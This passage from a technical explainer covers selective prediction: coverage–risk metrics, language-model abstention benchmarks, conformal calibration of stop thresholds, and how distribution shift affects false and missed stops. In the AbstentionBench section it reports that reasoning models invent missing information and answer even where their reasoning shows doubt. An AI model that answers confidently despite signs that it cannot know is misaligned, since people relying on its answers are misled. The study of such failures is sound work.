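Here, a is the accuracy with no stops, and A is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Both systems have a = 0.9, so even a perfect ordering would give each an AUGRC of 0.5%. Any AUGRC above that depends on A, which is about 0.79 for System A and 0.82 for System B.

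The problem also occurs in practice. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 scores on six datasets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six. On CIFAR-10, AURC ranked one method above another that was more accurate and better at ordering its answers. The better method made 446 errors, and four very confident ones accounted for the largest peaks in its curve. The images behind the most confident errors were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC was partly measuring mistakes in the dataset.

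For someone choosing a system for a particular job, the risk at the planned coverage is more useful than either area. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes this comparison and its reverse, which sets a limit on risk and finds the highest coverage within it. With a limit of 5%, System A can run at 80% coverage and System B at about 86%. But any such figure applies to only one setting. At 50% coverage the two systems are tied, and at 5% coverage System B is much worse.

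A benchmark that deducts points for wrong answers also reduces the curve to one number, because it scores the system at only one point on the curve. With 3 points off for each error, System A scores 600 if it answers everything, 640 at 80% coverage and 460 at 50%. The score therefore depends on both the quality of the system and where the developer set the threshold. A system with a good curve could score low because its threshold was badly chosen, and changing the threshold would raise the score without retraining.

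### How well language models abstain

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these tests of language models. It evaluates 20 models, released up to early 2025, on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. Many of the questions have no proper answer because nobody knows it, the question assumes something false, or a detail is missing. For example, one question is how much of a drug to give a dog, with the dose per kilogram stated but not the dog's weight. The researchers made unanswerable maths and science problems by deleting the background information from ordinary test questions.

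Another language model classified each reply as an abstention or not, with 88% accuracy on a sample that people had checked. The main measure was recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. The rate of missed stops is one minus recall. Recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on a set of medical cases. In the Llama family, increasing model size from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference to recall.

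Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from, and the drop also appeared in maths and science. When Kirichenko and colleagues let one of them reason for longer, up to about 4,000 tokens, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. The models often invented information that was missing from the question. False stops were uncommon, so on these questions the models were much too willing to answer.

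The reasoning text contained more expressions of doubt than the final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable, but answer anyway. If so, these models already produce a usable uncertainty score but lack a rule that acts on it. Kirichenko and colleagues found that describing in the instructions when to abstain raised recall without adding many false stops, which fits this explanation. They doubt that instructions can repair the underlying reasoning about uncertainty.

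AbstentionBench records each model's default behaviour, which is only one point on the curve of coverage against risk. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, February 2026) reports figures for several points. In the paper's system, a language model splits a scientific question into conditions, and a separate model checks each condition against the evidence. The confidence score is the widest margin between support and contradiction on any essential condition. The table gives the paper's results for PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. The last column is calculated here from the paper's accuracy figures, adding one point for each right answer and subtracting one for each wrong answer.

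| Model | Error rate, all questions | Error rate at 90% coverage | Error rate at 80% coverage | Points per 100 questions, answering all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 Large | 44.0% | 45.1% | 46.3% | 12 |
| GPT-4o mini | 51.5% | 54.2% | 56.0% | −3 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 56.0% | 57.5% | 59.0% | −12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.0% | 63.3% | 61.9% | −20 |
| Mistral Large | 62.5% | 65.1% | 66.3% | −25 |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 65.0% | 67.5% | 65.6% | −30 |

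Even with this mild penalty, five of the six models would have done better by refusing every question. At 80% coverage, every model had a higher error rate than when it answered every question, so the score was discarding answers that were better than average. Abdaljalil and colleagues nevertheless write that abstaining often halves the risk. The areas under the curves are lower than these error rates, which suggests that the risk does fall at much lower coverage. We can learn little about the models' own judgement from their ranking, because the same checking model set the confidence for all six.

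On their other dataset, SciFact, which consists of scientific claims to support or refute, the error rate fell from about 60% to about 50% at 80% coverage. FLAN-T5 had the worst AURC of the six models but the lowest risk at 80% coverage, so the best model again depended on the measure. Neither figure is strong evidence, though, because when Abdaljalil and colleagues switched off the evidence check, the system gave the same non-committal answer to every claim and scored 100%. That can happen only if every claim in the test had that answer as its correct label.

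In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (July 2026), Salem, Pontes and colleagues gave three small models multiple-choice questions and set a 10% limit on the error rate within each group of questions, such as the hard ones. On the school science questions of ARC Challenge, two of the models stayed within the limit in all 500 resampled trials, but their coverage was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold for all questions. On the harder MMLU-Pro, one of those two, Qwen3-4B, abstained on everything. A score that ranked all its correct answers above its wrong ones would have let it answer every question it could get right, so the 10% limit was too strict for the score used in the study.

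## Setting the threshold from calibration data

A coverage–risk curve is estimated from a limited number of labelled cases. An engineer who picks the point that looks best on it will often see more errors in use than the curve showed, because that point looked best partly by chance. Several procedures add a margin to allow for this. Some limit the error rate when the system acts, while others limit the rate of false stops or the average harm per case. All of them assume that new cases come from the same source as the calibration data, which is rarely quite true in deployment.

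### Searching for the loosest acceptable threshold

Geifman and El-Yaniv start from a target error rate and a small probability, δ, of missing it. Their method looks for the threshold with the highest coverage that still meets the target:

1. Run the system on labelled cases that played no part in its training, and sort them by uncertainty score.
2. Try the threshold that accepts about half of them. Count the accepted cases, n, and the errors among them, k.
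3. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the true error rate. This is the rate b at which k or fewer errors in n cases would be an unlikely piece of luck.
4. If b is below the target, try a looser threshold. If not, try a stricter one.
5. Repeat, halving the remaining range each time. With 1,000 cases this takes ten rounds.

The bound is the value of b that solves

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) × b^j × (1−b)^(n−j) = δ

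where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. Suppose the system makes 5 errors in 500 accepted cases. The observed rate is 1%, but with δ = 5% the bound is about 2.1%. If the true rate were 2.1%, the system would still make 5 errors or fewer about one time in twenty.

That figure applies to a single threshold chosen in advance. Testing ten thresholds gives ten chances for one to pass by luck, so Geifman and El-Yaniv divide δ by the number of thresholds tested. Each test then gets 0.5%, and the bound for the same 5 errors rises to about 2.8%. A company with a 2% limit would have to make its system stop more often or label more cases.

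Dividing δ by ten is enough if a stricter threshold never has a higher true error rate. Some scores don't meet this condition, as Abdaljalil and colleagues found on biomedical questions. The search can then miss the best threshold. The margin may also be too small, because each threshold the search tries depends on chance results in earlier rounds. Dividing δ by the number of all candidate thresholds is safer, though it reduces coverage somewhat.

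The method limits how often the system is wrong when it acts, but it doesn't limit false stops. With a 2% target and δ = 0.1%, Geifman and El-Yaniv's network for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in a hundred classes, answered only 21% of the images. Under the same target, one of their ImageNet networks answered 26%, or 59% when an answer counted as right if any of the network's top five guesses was right. The error rate on fresh images stayed below the bound in every test they reported, but they had about 5,000 calibration images for CIFAR-100 and 25,000 for ImageNet.

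### Setting the false-stop rate from safe runs

A robot company may have thousands of hours of uneventful driving and almost no recorded accidents. It can still set a threshold using split conformal calibration, a form of the conformal prediction that Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing in the late 1990s. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the general recipe. For a caution threshold it works like this:

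1. Record n runs in which the normal action was fine throughout.
2. Note the highest uncertainty score in each run.
3. Choose an acceptable false-stop rate, α.
4. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and use the one ranked ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as the threshold. The brackets mean "round up".

With 99 safe runs and α = 5%, the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. A new safe run brings the total to 100, and its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in the top five, which has a 5% chance. Each run counts as one case however long it lasts, so the 5% is the share of safe runs with any false stop. This keeps false stops from building up over long tasks. The company needs at least 19 runs for α = 5%, because with fewer the formula gives a rank higher than the number of runs.

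The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the company might have recorded. Each set gives a threshold with its own false-stop rate, which will be between about 2% and 9% nine times in ten. With 999 runs, the range narrows to about 4% to 6%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) shows the same effect on simulated data. With 100 calibration cases instead of 1,000, the results varied so much that the promised average was a poor guide to what a particular system would do. To be 95% confident that its false-stop rate is below 5%, a company with 99 runs would need to set the threshold at the 98th smallest score, which lowers the average rate to 2%.

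This calculation uses only safe runs, so it doesn't limit how often the robot fails to stop in hazardous ones. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that conformal guarantees hold even when the score is random noise, although the results are useless. A robot with a random score would stop in 5% of its safe runs, as guaranteed, but also in only 5% of its hazardous runs.

The company could also limit missed stops by calibrating on hazardous runs. If it collects 19 of them and sets the robot to stop whenever its score reaches the lowest of their 19 peak scores, the robot will miss 5% of new hazards on average. But the delivery company in the earlier example meets 10 hazards in 100,000 tasks, so it would need about 190,000 tasks to collect 19. This threshold may also be far stricter than the one from safe runs. In that case no single threshold meets both limits, and the company needs a score that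 better separates hazardous runs from safe ones.

### Limiting the average harm per case

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method from yes-or-no outcomes to any loss with a known maximum, B. The engineer measures the total loss on n calibration cases at each threshold and chooses the loosest one for which

(total loss + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra B stands for the next case. Its outcome is unknown, so the formula assumes the worst.

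For the delivery robot, the loss could be 1 when the robot acts and does harm, and 0 otherwise. With 999 calibration cases and a target of 1%, the company would choose the loosest threshold that lets through at most 9 mistakes, since (9 + 1)/1,000 is 1%. This limits the share of all situations that end in an uncaught mistake, which is the generalised risk that Traub and colleagues recommend.

The guarantee is again an average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) specifies that the average is taken over both the calibration data and the new case. In one of Angelopoulos and colleagues' tests, a program marked growths in images of the gut, and the loss was the fraction of each growth that it missed. The target was 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average loss was 9.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. A hospital that calibrated once could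 easily have an average loss of 11%.

The proof requires that a stricter threshold never increases the loss. The error rate among accepted cases does not meet this condition. If a system makes 5 errors in 100 accepted cases, and a stricter threshold removes 20 correct answers, the rate rises from 5% to 6.25%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition, the formula can fail by any amount up to the maximum loss.

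Angelopoulos (2026) shows in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* that a weaker form of the guarantee still holds if removing one calibration case hardly changes the outcome. He estimates this effect by resampling the calibration data, then tightens the target by that amount. On ImageNet, with 1,000 calibration images and a target of 90% accuracy on accepted images, the correction was only 0.6 points and raised accuracy from just under 90% to just over. An older procedure called Learn then Test, which limits the error rate with 90% confidence instead of on average, accepted noticeably fewer images. The correction is practical, but Angelopoulos hasn't proved that resampling always estimates it correctly.

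*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves guarantees for a fixed list of candidate thresholds, provided that the calibration set is large relative to the list. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows how to improve any valid version of the original conformal risk control method, but still requires that a more cautious action never increases the loss.

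In *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, Xu, Guo and Wei (2026) use two thresholds. The first determines which cases the system accepts, and they choose it to reach a minimum coverage, such as 70%. The second determines how many possible answers the system gives for each accepted case. They choose it so that, for example, at least 90% of those answer sets contain the right answer. An exact version recalculates the first threshold for every new case. Another version, which needs less computation, calculates both thresholds once, and its guarantee holds with a chosen probability. The two versions performed almost identically in tests.

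On CIFAR-10, with 70% coverage and a 10% limit on misses, the version that needs less computation produced answer sets that missed the right label 9.6% of the time and held about 2.5 of the ten labels on average. Geifman and El-Yaniv's network gave a single answer on 79% of CIFAR-10 images with an error rate below 1%. Both guarantees held, so the gap probably reflects the quality of the underlying networks. Xu and colleagues used theirs without extra tuning.

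An answer set suits a doctor who wants a shortlist of diagnoses, but a robot has to choose one action, such as turning left or right. Its makers might let it act only when the set contains one answer, but the guarantee doesn't apply to those cases alone. If 10% of all sets are wrong and 40% contain a single answer, as many as a quarter of the single answers could be wrong. Xu and colleagues also give no guarantee for rejected cases, which they leave to a person or a more specialised model.

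### How many clean cases a claim needs

If a system has no failures in n cases, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. A system with failure rate p has probability (1−p)^n of completing n cases without a failure, and that probability falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. A company that wants to claim a failure rate below 0.1% therefore needs about 3,000 cases without a failure. If one case fails, the company needs about 4,700 in total.

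When hazards are rare, even 3,000 clean cases show very little about the monitor. The delivery company meets one hazard in 10,000 tasks, so it would expect 0.3 hazards in 3,000. A robot with no monitor would have about a three-in-four chance of completing those tasks without meeting a hazard. The claim of "below 0.1%" would be true, but mostly because the pavements are safe.

The number of tasks needed is much larger for severe harm. To show that fewer than one task in a million injures someone, the company would need about 3 million tasks without an injury. A fleet of 100 robots that each do 50 tasks a day would take 600 days. Any update to the model in that time could change its scores, so strictly speaking the count would start again.

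Conformal risk control has the same difficulty, because B grows with the worst possible outcome. Suppose the company treats a serious injury as equal to 10,000 stops and wants an average loss of at most 1 stop per task. Even if nothing goes wrong in calibration, 10,000/(n + 1) must be at most 1, so the company needs 9,999 calibration tasks before it can let the robot act at all.

One way to address this is to stage hazards. If the monitor catches 59 staged hazards out of 59, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of missed stops is 5%. Staging 59 hazards is feasible, but the bound applies only to hazards like those somebody thought to stage. Another option is to count near misses, such as sudden braking, which happen more often than collisions. This helps only if the monitor handles near misses and collisions in a similar way, and there may be too few collisions to check whether it does.

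For the worst outcomes, it seems better not to rely on a calibrated threshold alone. A software agent can ask for approval before it sends any large payment, however low its uncertainty score. A rule like this causes some false stops, but it doesn't depend on a probability that nobody has enough data to estimate.

### Groups that an average hides

Suppose a delivery robot stops falsely in 1% of its runs on smooth pavements and in 81% of its runs on cobbled streets (invented figures). If 5% of its runs are on cobbles, its overall false-stop rate is 5%. This meets the company's 5% limit, but people on cobbled streets don't get most of their parcels. Similarly, a software agent that rarely interrupts its user overall may still stop at nearly every database task.

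A threshold that keeps errors within a limit on average can also fail when the mix of questions changes. Salem and colleagues calibrated a single threshold for language models on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions from ARC Challenge, with a 10% limit on errors. When they tested it on a mix in which half the questions were hard, the error rate passed the limit in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B and 32% for Llama 3.1 8B. With a separate threshold for each level of difficulty, the error rate never passed the limit for either model. They had defined difficulty by each model's own uncertainty score, which might have exaggerated the effect. When they used another model's score, the single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials.

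Salem and colleagues' full method arranges the groups in a tree, with all questions at the top, then subjects, then levels of difficulty. Each group gets its own threshold from the same kind of binomial bound that Geifman and El-Yaniv use. To make all the bounds hold at once, the method divides δ by the number of groups. It first checks a question against the threshold of its narrowest group. If the question fails, it can still pass the threshold of a wider group. The method calibrates that wider threshold on the questions that failed the narrower groups' thresholds.

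The table gives their results on ARC Challenge without any change in the mix of questions, over 500 resampled trials.

| Model | Thresholds | Questions answered | Error rate among answers | Trials above the 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Single | 84.9% | 7.0% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | By group | 47.8% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Single | 69.5% | 6.7% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | By group | 47.5% | 2.0% | 0% |
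| Gemma 3 4B | Single | 29.4% | 5.4% | 9.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | By group | 8.4% | 2.5% | 3.0% |

Salem and colleagues acknowledge that, by the 3/n rule, no violations in 500 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.6%. The real uncertainty is probably larger because the trials reuse the same 1,172 questions.

The single threshold broke the limit in about 10% of trials, although δ was 5%. Salem and colleagues blame the small calibration set, but a valid bound already allows for its size, so two other causes seem more likely. They tested 100 candidate thresholds and picked the loosest one that passed, without correcting for the number tested. They also counted a violation whenever the error rate exceeded 10% in a test half of about 586 questions, which can happen by chance when the true rate is below 10%.

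The group thresholds were also very strict. For Qwen3-4B, they added about 37 stops per 100 questions and prevented about 5 errors, so roughly 32 of the extra stops were false. This is worthwhile only if an error is more than about seven times as bad as a stop. Salem and colleagues then tuned a single threshold to answer the same share of questions as the group method, and it protected the worst-off group about as well in five of six comparisons. Most of the improvement therefore came from answering fewer questions. The group method still has the advantages of offering a formal guarantee and finding a safe level automatically.

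Small groups are hard to certify. To meet a 10% error limit with 95% confidence, a group needs at least 29 calibration cases, even if all of them are correct. Salem and colleagues set the minimum group size at 30. But if five groups evenly split the 5% chance of wrongly certifying a group, each needs at least 44 cases, so a group of 30 could never pass. Dividing each of MMLU-Pro's 14 subject categories into three difficulty levels would create 42 groups at the finest level alone.

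Limiting errors in every group can also worsen the problem on the cobbled streets, because the method can always meet the limit by stopping. Salem and colleagues warn that some groups may get less service and advise operators to monitor how often the system answers each group. The delivery company could also apply split conformal calibration to safe runs on cobbles alone, which would bring false stops there down to 5% on average. It would then need separate evidence about missed stops on cobbles, because the new threshold would be looser on the streets where the robot has the least experience.

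## Keeping the threshold useful when deployment differs from calibration

The guaranteed false-stop rate of a calibrated threshold depends on an assumption that statisticians call exchangeability. Suppose the delivery company shuffles its 99 calibration runs together with one new run. The runs are exchangeable if their scores give no clue to which one is new. If the company calibrates in June and the robot drives in November, a high score is a clue that the run is new, and the guarantee no longer holds.

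Exchangeability can also fail when nothing in the world has changed. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) predicted how many cycles simulated jet engines had left, with an interval around each prediction that should contain the true value 95% of the time. When they calibrated a standard conformal method on engines that the model had not trained on, 96% of the intervals for new engines contained the true value. Only 90% did when they calibrated on unused readings from the training engines, and 78% in the worst band of remaining life. The model's errors were smaller on engines it had trained on, so calibrating on those engines made the intervals too narrow. The delivery company should likewise calibrate on streets and robots that were not used in training.

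### How a harmless shift multiplies false stops

Suppose the scores of harmless runs follow a bell curve, and the company sets the threshold so that 1% of them exceed it. The threshold is about 2.33 standard deviations above the average score. The next district has red-brick pavements, which are just as safe but harder for the world model to predict, so the average score rises by one standard deviation. The threshold is now only 1.33 standard deviations above the average, so about 9% of harmless runs exceed it.

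| Rise in the average score | False stops, threshold set for 1% | False stops, threshold set for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.1% |
| Half a standard deviation | 3% | 0.5% |
| One | 9% | 2% |
| Two | 37% | 14% |
| Three | 75% | 46% |

A wider spread of scores has a similar effect. If the average stays the same but the standard deviation doubles, false stops rise from 1% to 12%.

Raising the threshold by one standard deviation brings false stops back to 1%, but whether this is safe depends on how hazards score in the new district. The company's monitor caught 90% of hazards in the old district. If hazards in the new district also score one standard deviation higher, it still catches 90%. If they score the same as before, it catches only about 61%. The company can't find out which is the case from harmless runs alone.

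### When confidence stays high without evidence

Scores can also fall when they should rise. Suppose the robot drives at dusk, when dark images are easy to predict because they contain little detail. If every score drops by one standard deviation, false stops fall from 1% to about 0.04%, and the share of hazards the monitor catches falls from 90% to 61%. The operators would notice only that the system stopped less often, and might think it had improved.

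Ortiz tested for this by removing evidence. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered the same 300 questions about videos twice, once from about 18 frames of each video and once from 6. Its median stated confidence was 0.9 both times. The average probability that the model assigned to its top answer rose slightly with fewer frames, from 0.870 to 0.876.

These figures don't show that the threshold failed, though. At a cut-off of 0.71, the model answered 53.7% of questions with 6 frames, down from 63.7%, and its error rate stayed at about 9%. Neighbouring frames often show nearly the same scene, so the number of frames is a poor measure of evidence. This weakens Ortiz's argument that losing two-thirds of the frames should have lowered confidence much more. With no cut-off, accuracy fell by only about 4 points, and average stated confidence fell by about 3.

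The failure is clearer in parts of the data. On descriptive questions, such as who or what is in the video, the model gave 81 answers above the cut-off in both conditions, but its errors rose from 6 to 11. The increase could be chance. Ortiz got better evidence from a test that used frames from only the first half of each video. Accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, while the average probability of the top answer fell only from 0.871 to 0.861.

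*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger failure in a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, that picks one answer from a list. The model was right 73% of the time on familiar types of tasks but only 18% of the time when sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories. On those messages, its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 47 points on average. Fine-tuning on other tasks did not solve this. On the bank messages and a set of financial tweets, even the most confident 5% of its decisions were wrong 30% to 60% of the time.

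Some models have this problem because of their design. A model built from decision trees treats any input beyond its training range like the most extreme input it has seen. Lawal and colleagues trained such models on buildings with up to 25% glazing and tested them on buildings with 40%. Two of the models predicted the same heating load as at 25%, with intervals that were no wider. For each tree-based model, at most 4% of the intervals contained the true value. Gaussian processes widen their intervals away from the training data, but sometimes they widen them too much. On data from ship engines, one version gave intervals twice as wide as the whole range of real values. These intervals always contained the true value but were too wide to be useful.

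### Reweighting the calibration cases

If only the mix of situations has changed, the company can correct for it before the first delivery. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration case x a weight:

w(x) = how common x is in deployment / how common x is in the calibration data

The company then sets the threshold from the weighted scores. Suppose 100 of 1,000 safe calibration runs were on wet pavements, and the robot stopped falsely in 5.5% of wet runs and 0.5% of dry ones, or 1% overall (invented figures). If half of all runs in the new district are wet, the false-stop rate there would be 3%. Reweighting gives the same 3% by counting each wet calibration run 5 times and each dry one about 0.56 times. The company can then raise the threshold until the weighted rate is 1% again. It can do this before it has any outcomes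 from the new district, as long as it knows how often the pavements there are wet.

Reweighting makes the calibration set effectively smaller, because a few cases carry most of the weight. The effective sample size is (Σw)² / Σw², which is 360 in this example, although the company recorded 1,000 runs.

The method also makes two assumptions. First, every kind of situation in the new district must occur in the calibration data. If the data has no icy runs, for example, no weighting can make up for that. Second, each kind of situation must be alike in both districts, so wet pavements must not be more slippery in the new district than in the old one.

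Lawal and colleagues compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets as these assumptions weakened, using 95% intervals throughout. In the mild shift, the mix of cases changed but the old and new data overlapped. Intervals from an unweighted conformal method contained the true value 91% of the time on average, and 83% in the worst group of cases. Weighting raised these figures to 95% and 91%, not counting the cases where the weighted method stopped.

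The method stops when the new case's own weight is more than 5% of the total, because no finite interval can then meet the 95% target. On two small datasets with effective sample sizes of 12 and 7, it stopped on 54% and 76% of cases. On the four datasets with effective sample sizes above 120, it stopped on at most 1% of cases. Lawal and colleagues repeated the test with exact weights, which they could calculate because they had created the shift. The method stopped on 28% of cases instead of 26%, so the stops came from a shortage of relevant cases rather than from badly estimated weights.

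In the hard shift, five datasets went beyond the range of the training data. One, for example, had concrete older than any in the training set. Of the other two, one had a new kind of engine fault and the other covered an air-quality sensor's first winter. Averaged over all seven datasets, the intervals from the 11 methods that always gave an answer contained the true value only 40% to 75% of the time. The weighted method stopped on 98% of cases in the five out-of-range datasets. Many of these stops were justified. On the heavily glazed buildings, for example, the unweighted version's intervals contained the true value 4% of the time.

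Other stops were probably false. The weighted method stopped on 37% of the readings from engines with the new fault, although a simpler conformal method's intervals still contained the true value 94% of the time on those engines. The weighted method answered only 3% of the concrete cases, about eight per trial, and even then a third of its intervals missed the true value.

Cold weather and ageing changed how the air-quality sensor's readings related to the real level of carbon monoxide. From December to March, one method's intervals contained the true value only 69% to 74% of the time. The new data still looked familiar, because at most 1.6% of the winter readings were outside the earlier range on any one input. Reweighting can't correct this kind of change, and a check for unfamiliar inputs can't reliably detect it.

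### Bounds that loosen with the size of the shift

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2023) prove in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* that the guarantee weakens by no more than an amount that depends on the total variation distance between the calibration data and the new data. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The proof doesn't assume that anyone knows how conditions have changed.

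The simplest version applies to a threshold that is already fixed. If the false-stop rate was 1% and the distance is d, the new rate is at most 1% + d. In the bell-curve example, a rise of one standard deviation gives a distance of 38%, so the bound is 39%, but the real rate is 9%. For a rise of two standard deviations, the bound is 69% and the real rate is 37%. The bound is this loose because it has to cover every shift of that size, including the one that pushes the most scores over the threshold.

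Barber and colleagues also allow weights, so a company could count last week's runs more than last year's, which tightens the bound if conditions drift slowly. But estimating the distance still takes data from the new conditions. The bound is most useful for deciding how quickly to reduce the weight of old calibration data, and less useful as a guarantee for the first day in a new town.

### Calibrating on practice shifts

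A company can also deliberately include unfamiliar conditions in its calibration data. Saeed and colleagues calibrated two language models on four familiar tasks and two practice shifts (science questions and labelling the emotion in a text). They then tested three fine-tuned copies of each model on nine other shifts, for 27 tests per model. They aimed for errors in at most 10% of the answers given.

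| Rule for stopping | Qwen3-0.6B: answered | Qwen3-0.6B: errors | Tests above 10% | Qwen3-4B: answered | Qwen3-4B: errors | Tests above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal sets | 53.6% | 24.5% | 14 | 73.8% | 12.1% | 9 |
| Probability of top answer | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 |
| Learned uncertainty score | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 |

The conformal rule answered only when its set contained a single option. As with Xu and colleagues' answer sets, the guarantee doesn't apply to those answers alone, so Saeed and colleagues expected the error rate on those answers to exceed 10%. The 24.5% therefore reflects both the shift and the use of the guarantee for something it doesn't cover. The other two rules used the same procedure to certify a limit on errors among answers, so comparing them with each other is fairer. The learned score used the number of options and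 the gap between the two best answers, which probably helped it transfer between tasks with 4 options and tasks with 77.

The average error rates make the cautious rules look better than they are, because a test in which the model never answered counts as having no errors. The number of tests with error rates above 10% is harder to misread, but a model that always stopped would also get a perfect score on that measure. At a stricter target of 5%, thresholds certified on familiar tasks alone had no violations or almost none, but only because the small model answered nothing and the larger one answered 1.4% of questions.

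Saeed and colleagues got the best results by certifying one threshold on the familiar tasks and another on the practice shifts, then using the stricter of the two for everything. Errors exceeded 10% in 3 of 27 tests on the small model and 2 of 27 on the larger one. On the larger model, the share of questions answered fell from 60.1% to 52.7%. They found this rule after looking at the results, so it needs a new test, but it takes little effort to try. It relies on the practice shifts being at least as hard as the real ones.

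### Thresholds that update themselves

The methods so far choose a threshold before deployment. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the level after each outcome:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ × (α − e_t)

Here α is the target error rate, α_t is the rate the method calibrates for at step t, e_t is 1 if the method made an error at that step and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. The method becomes more conservative after an error and slightly less conservative after a success.

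To control false stops, the company can apply the same idea directly to the threshold τ after each harmless run:

τ_(t+1) = τ_t + η × (s_t − α)

Here s_t is 1 if the robot stopped falsely, and η is the step size. With a target of 1%, a false stop raises the threshold by 0.99η, and a run without one lowers it by 0.01η. The threshold settles where there is one false stop for every 99 other harmless runs.

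The guarantee follows from adding up the steps. After T harmless runs,

false-stop rate − α = (τ_(T+1) − τ_1) / (η × T)

If the scores stay within a fixed range, the threshold stays within that range too, plus at most one step at either end. The right-hand side then shrinks towards zero as T grows, however the conditions change. In the new district with red-brick pavements, the threshold has to rise by one standard deviation. If η is a tenth of a standard deviation, this takes 10 more false stops than the target allows. A larger step would adapt faster, but one unlucky false stop would raise the threshold a lot.

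This rule needs almost no assumptions about the new conditions, but it depends on knowing the outcomes. When the robot stops, it usually doesn't find out whether driving on would have been safe, so the company must decide how the rule should count unchecked stops. If the rule counts them as justified, s_t is always 0 and the threshold falls after every run until the robot stops everywhere. If it counts them as false, it holds the total stop rate at 1%, however dangerous the conditions are.

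Holding the stop rate constant makes the system ignore a lasting hazard. In another invented case, roadworks leave an open trench beside a route that 5% of runs use, and the scores there are rightly high. Although nobody has judged the trench safe, the rule raises the threshold until the robot stops in only 1% of all runs. Even if every stop is at the trench, the robot drives past it without stopping in at least four out of five runs on that route.

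The company could instead update on mistakes made while driving, since it can see those outcomes. But with 10 hazards in 100,000 tasks, there would rarely be a mistake to tighten the threshold, and every run without one would loosen it a little. The guarantee also covers only the long-run average, so a system could meet a 10% error limit by being right for nine days and wrong throughout the tenth.

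Online updating therefore suits tasks such as forecasting tomorrow's electricity demand, where the right answer soon arrives for every case, including those where the system stopped. For a robot, the company could have people review a random sample of stops and use only the reviewed stops to update the threshold, with a fixed limit on how far the threshold can rise. Lawal and colleagues suggest their air-quality data as a natural test of online methods, and say it is an open question how few labelled outcomes would be enough.

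### Recalibrating on site

Collecting new calibration data in the new place avoids most of these assumptions, but conditions there have to stay the same afterwards. For a 1% false-stop rate, the delivery company needs at least 99 safe runs in the new district. With exactly 99, the threshold is the highest of their peak scores. An employee has to supervise those runs, because the old threshold may not work there. With so few runs, the true false-stop rate has a one-in-twenty chance of being above 3%.

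Saeed and colleagues retrained the models on each new task, then set new thresholds using 160 labelled decisions from that task. The 160 decisions were enough for one of the three tasks, answering requests to a digital assistant. The old threshold allowed no answers on that task, while the new one let the small model answer 44.5% of requests with 4.5% errors and the larger model answer 67% with 3.5% errors. On the bank messages, no threshold met the 10% limit, so both models still refused everything. On the financial tweets, the small model got 2 of its 5 answers wrong, and the larger one got 6 of its 22 wrong.

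A new threshold can only help if the score still ranks cases roughly correctly. Lawal and colleagues found that it often does after a shift. When they used disagreement among five neural networks as the score, it was still higher where the errors were larger (median rank correlation 0.65 under the hard shift), although the intervals contained the true value only 60% of the time. A correction based on new data might fix the intervals, but they didn't test one. The decision-tree models' interval widths hardly tracked their errors, so rescaling them would not help.

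Bekov, Bekzhanov and Sadykov (2026), in *Calibrated Abstention for Reliable TCR–pMHC Binding Prediction under Epitope Shift*, also report that ranking cases by uncertainty still works when the inputs change. Their model predicts whether receptors on immune cells will bind to particular protein fragments, and they tested it on 15 fragments left out of its training. Stopping on the most uncertain 20% of cases reduced the error rate from 18.7% to 10.9%. This is weak evidence, because only about 4% of the pairs in the test bind, so a program that always answered "no" would be wrong about 4% of the time without ever stopping. The paper also reports that temperature scaling improved how well the model ranks pairs, which is impossible for this kind of model because the scaling leaves their order unchanged.

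The company also has to notice when to recalibrate. Saeed and colleagues tested several alarms on streams of decisions. When the mix of correct answers changed, alarms based on confidence or on unfamiliar inputs detected the change in at most 1% of the affected streams. An alarm that counted how often the model gave each answer detected it in 95% of streams on the small model and 99% on the larger one, after about 36 decisions. It also raised false alarms in 6% and 10% of unchanged streams, above the intended 5%.

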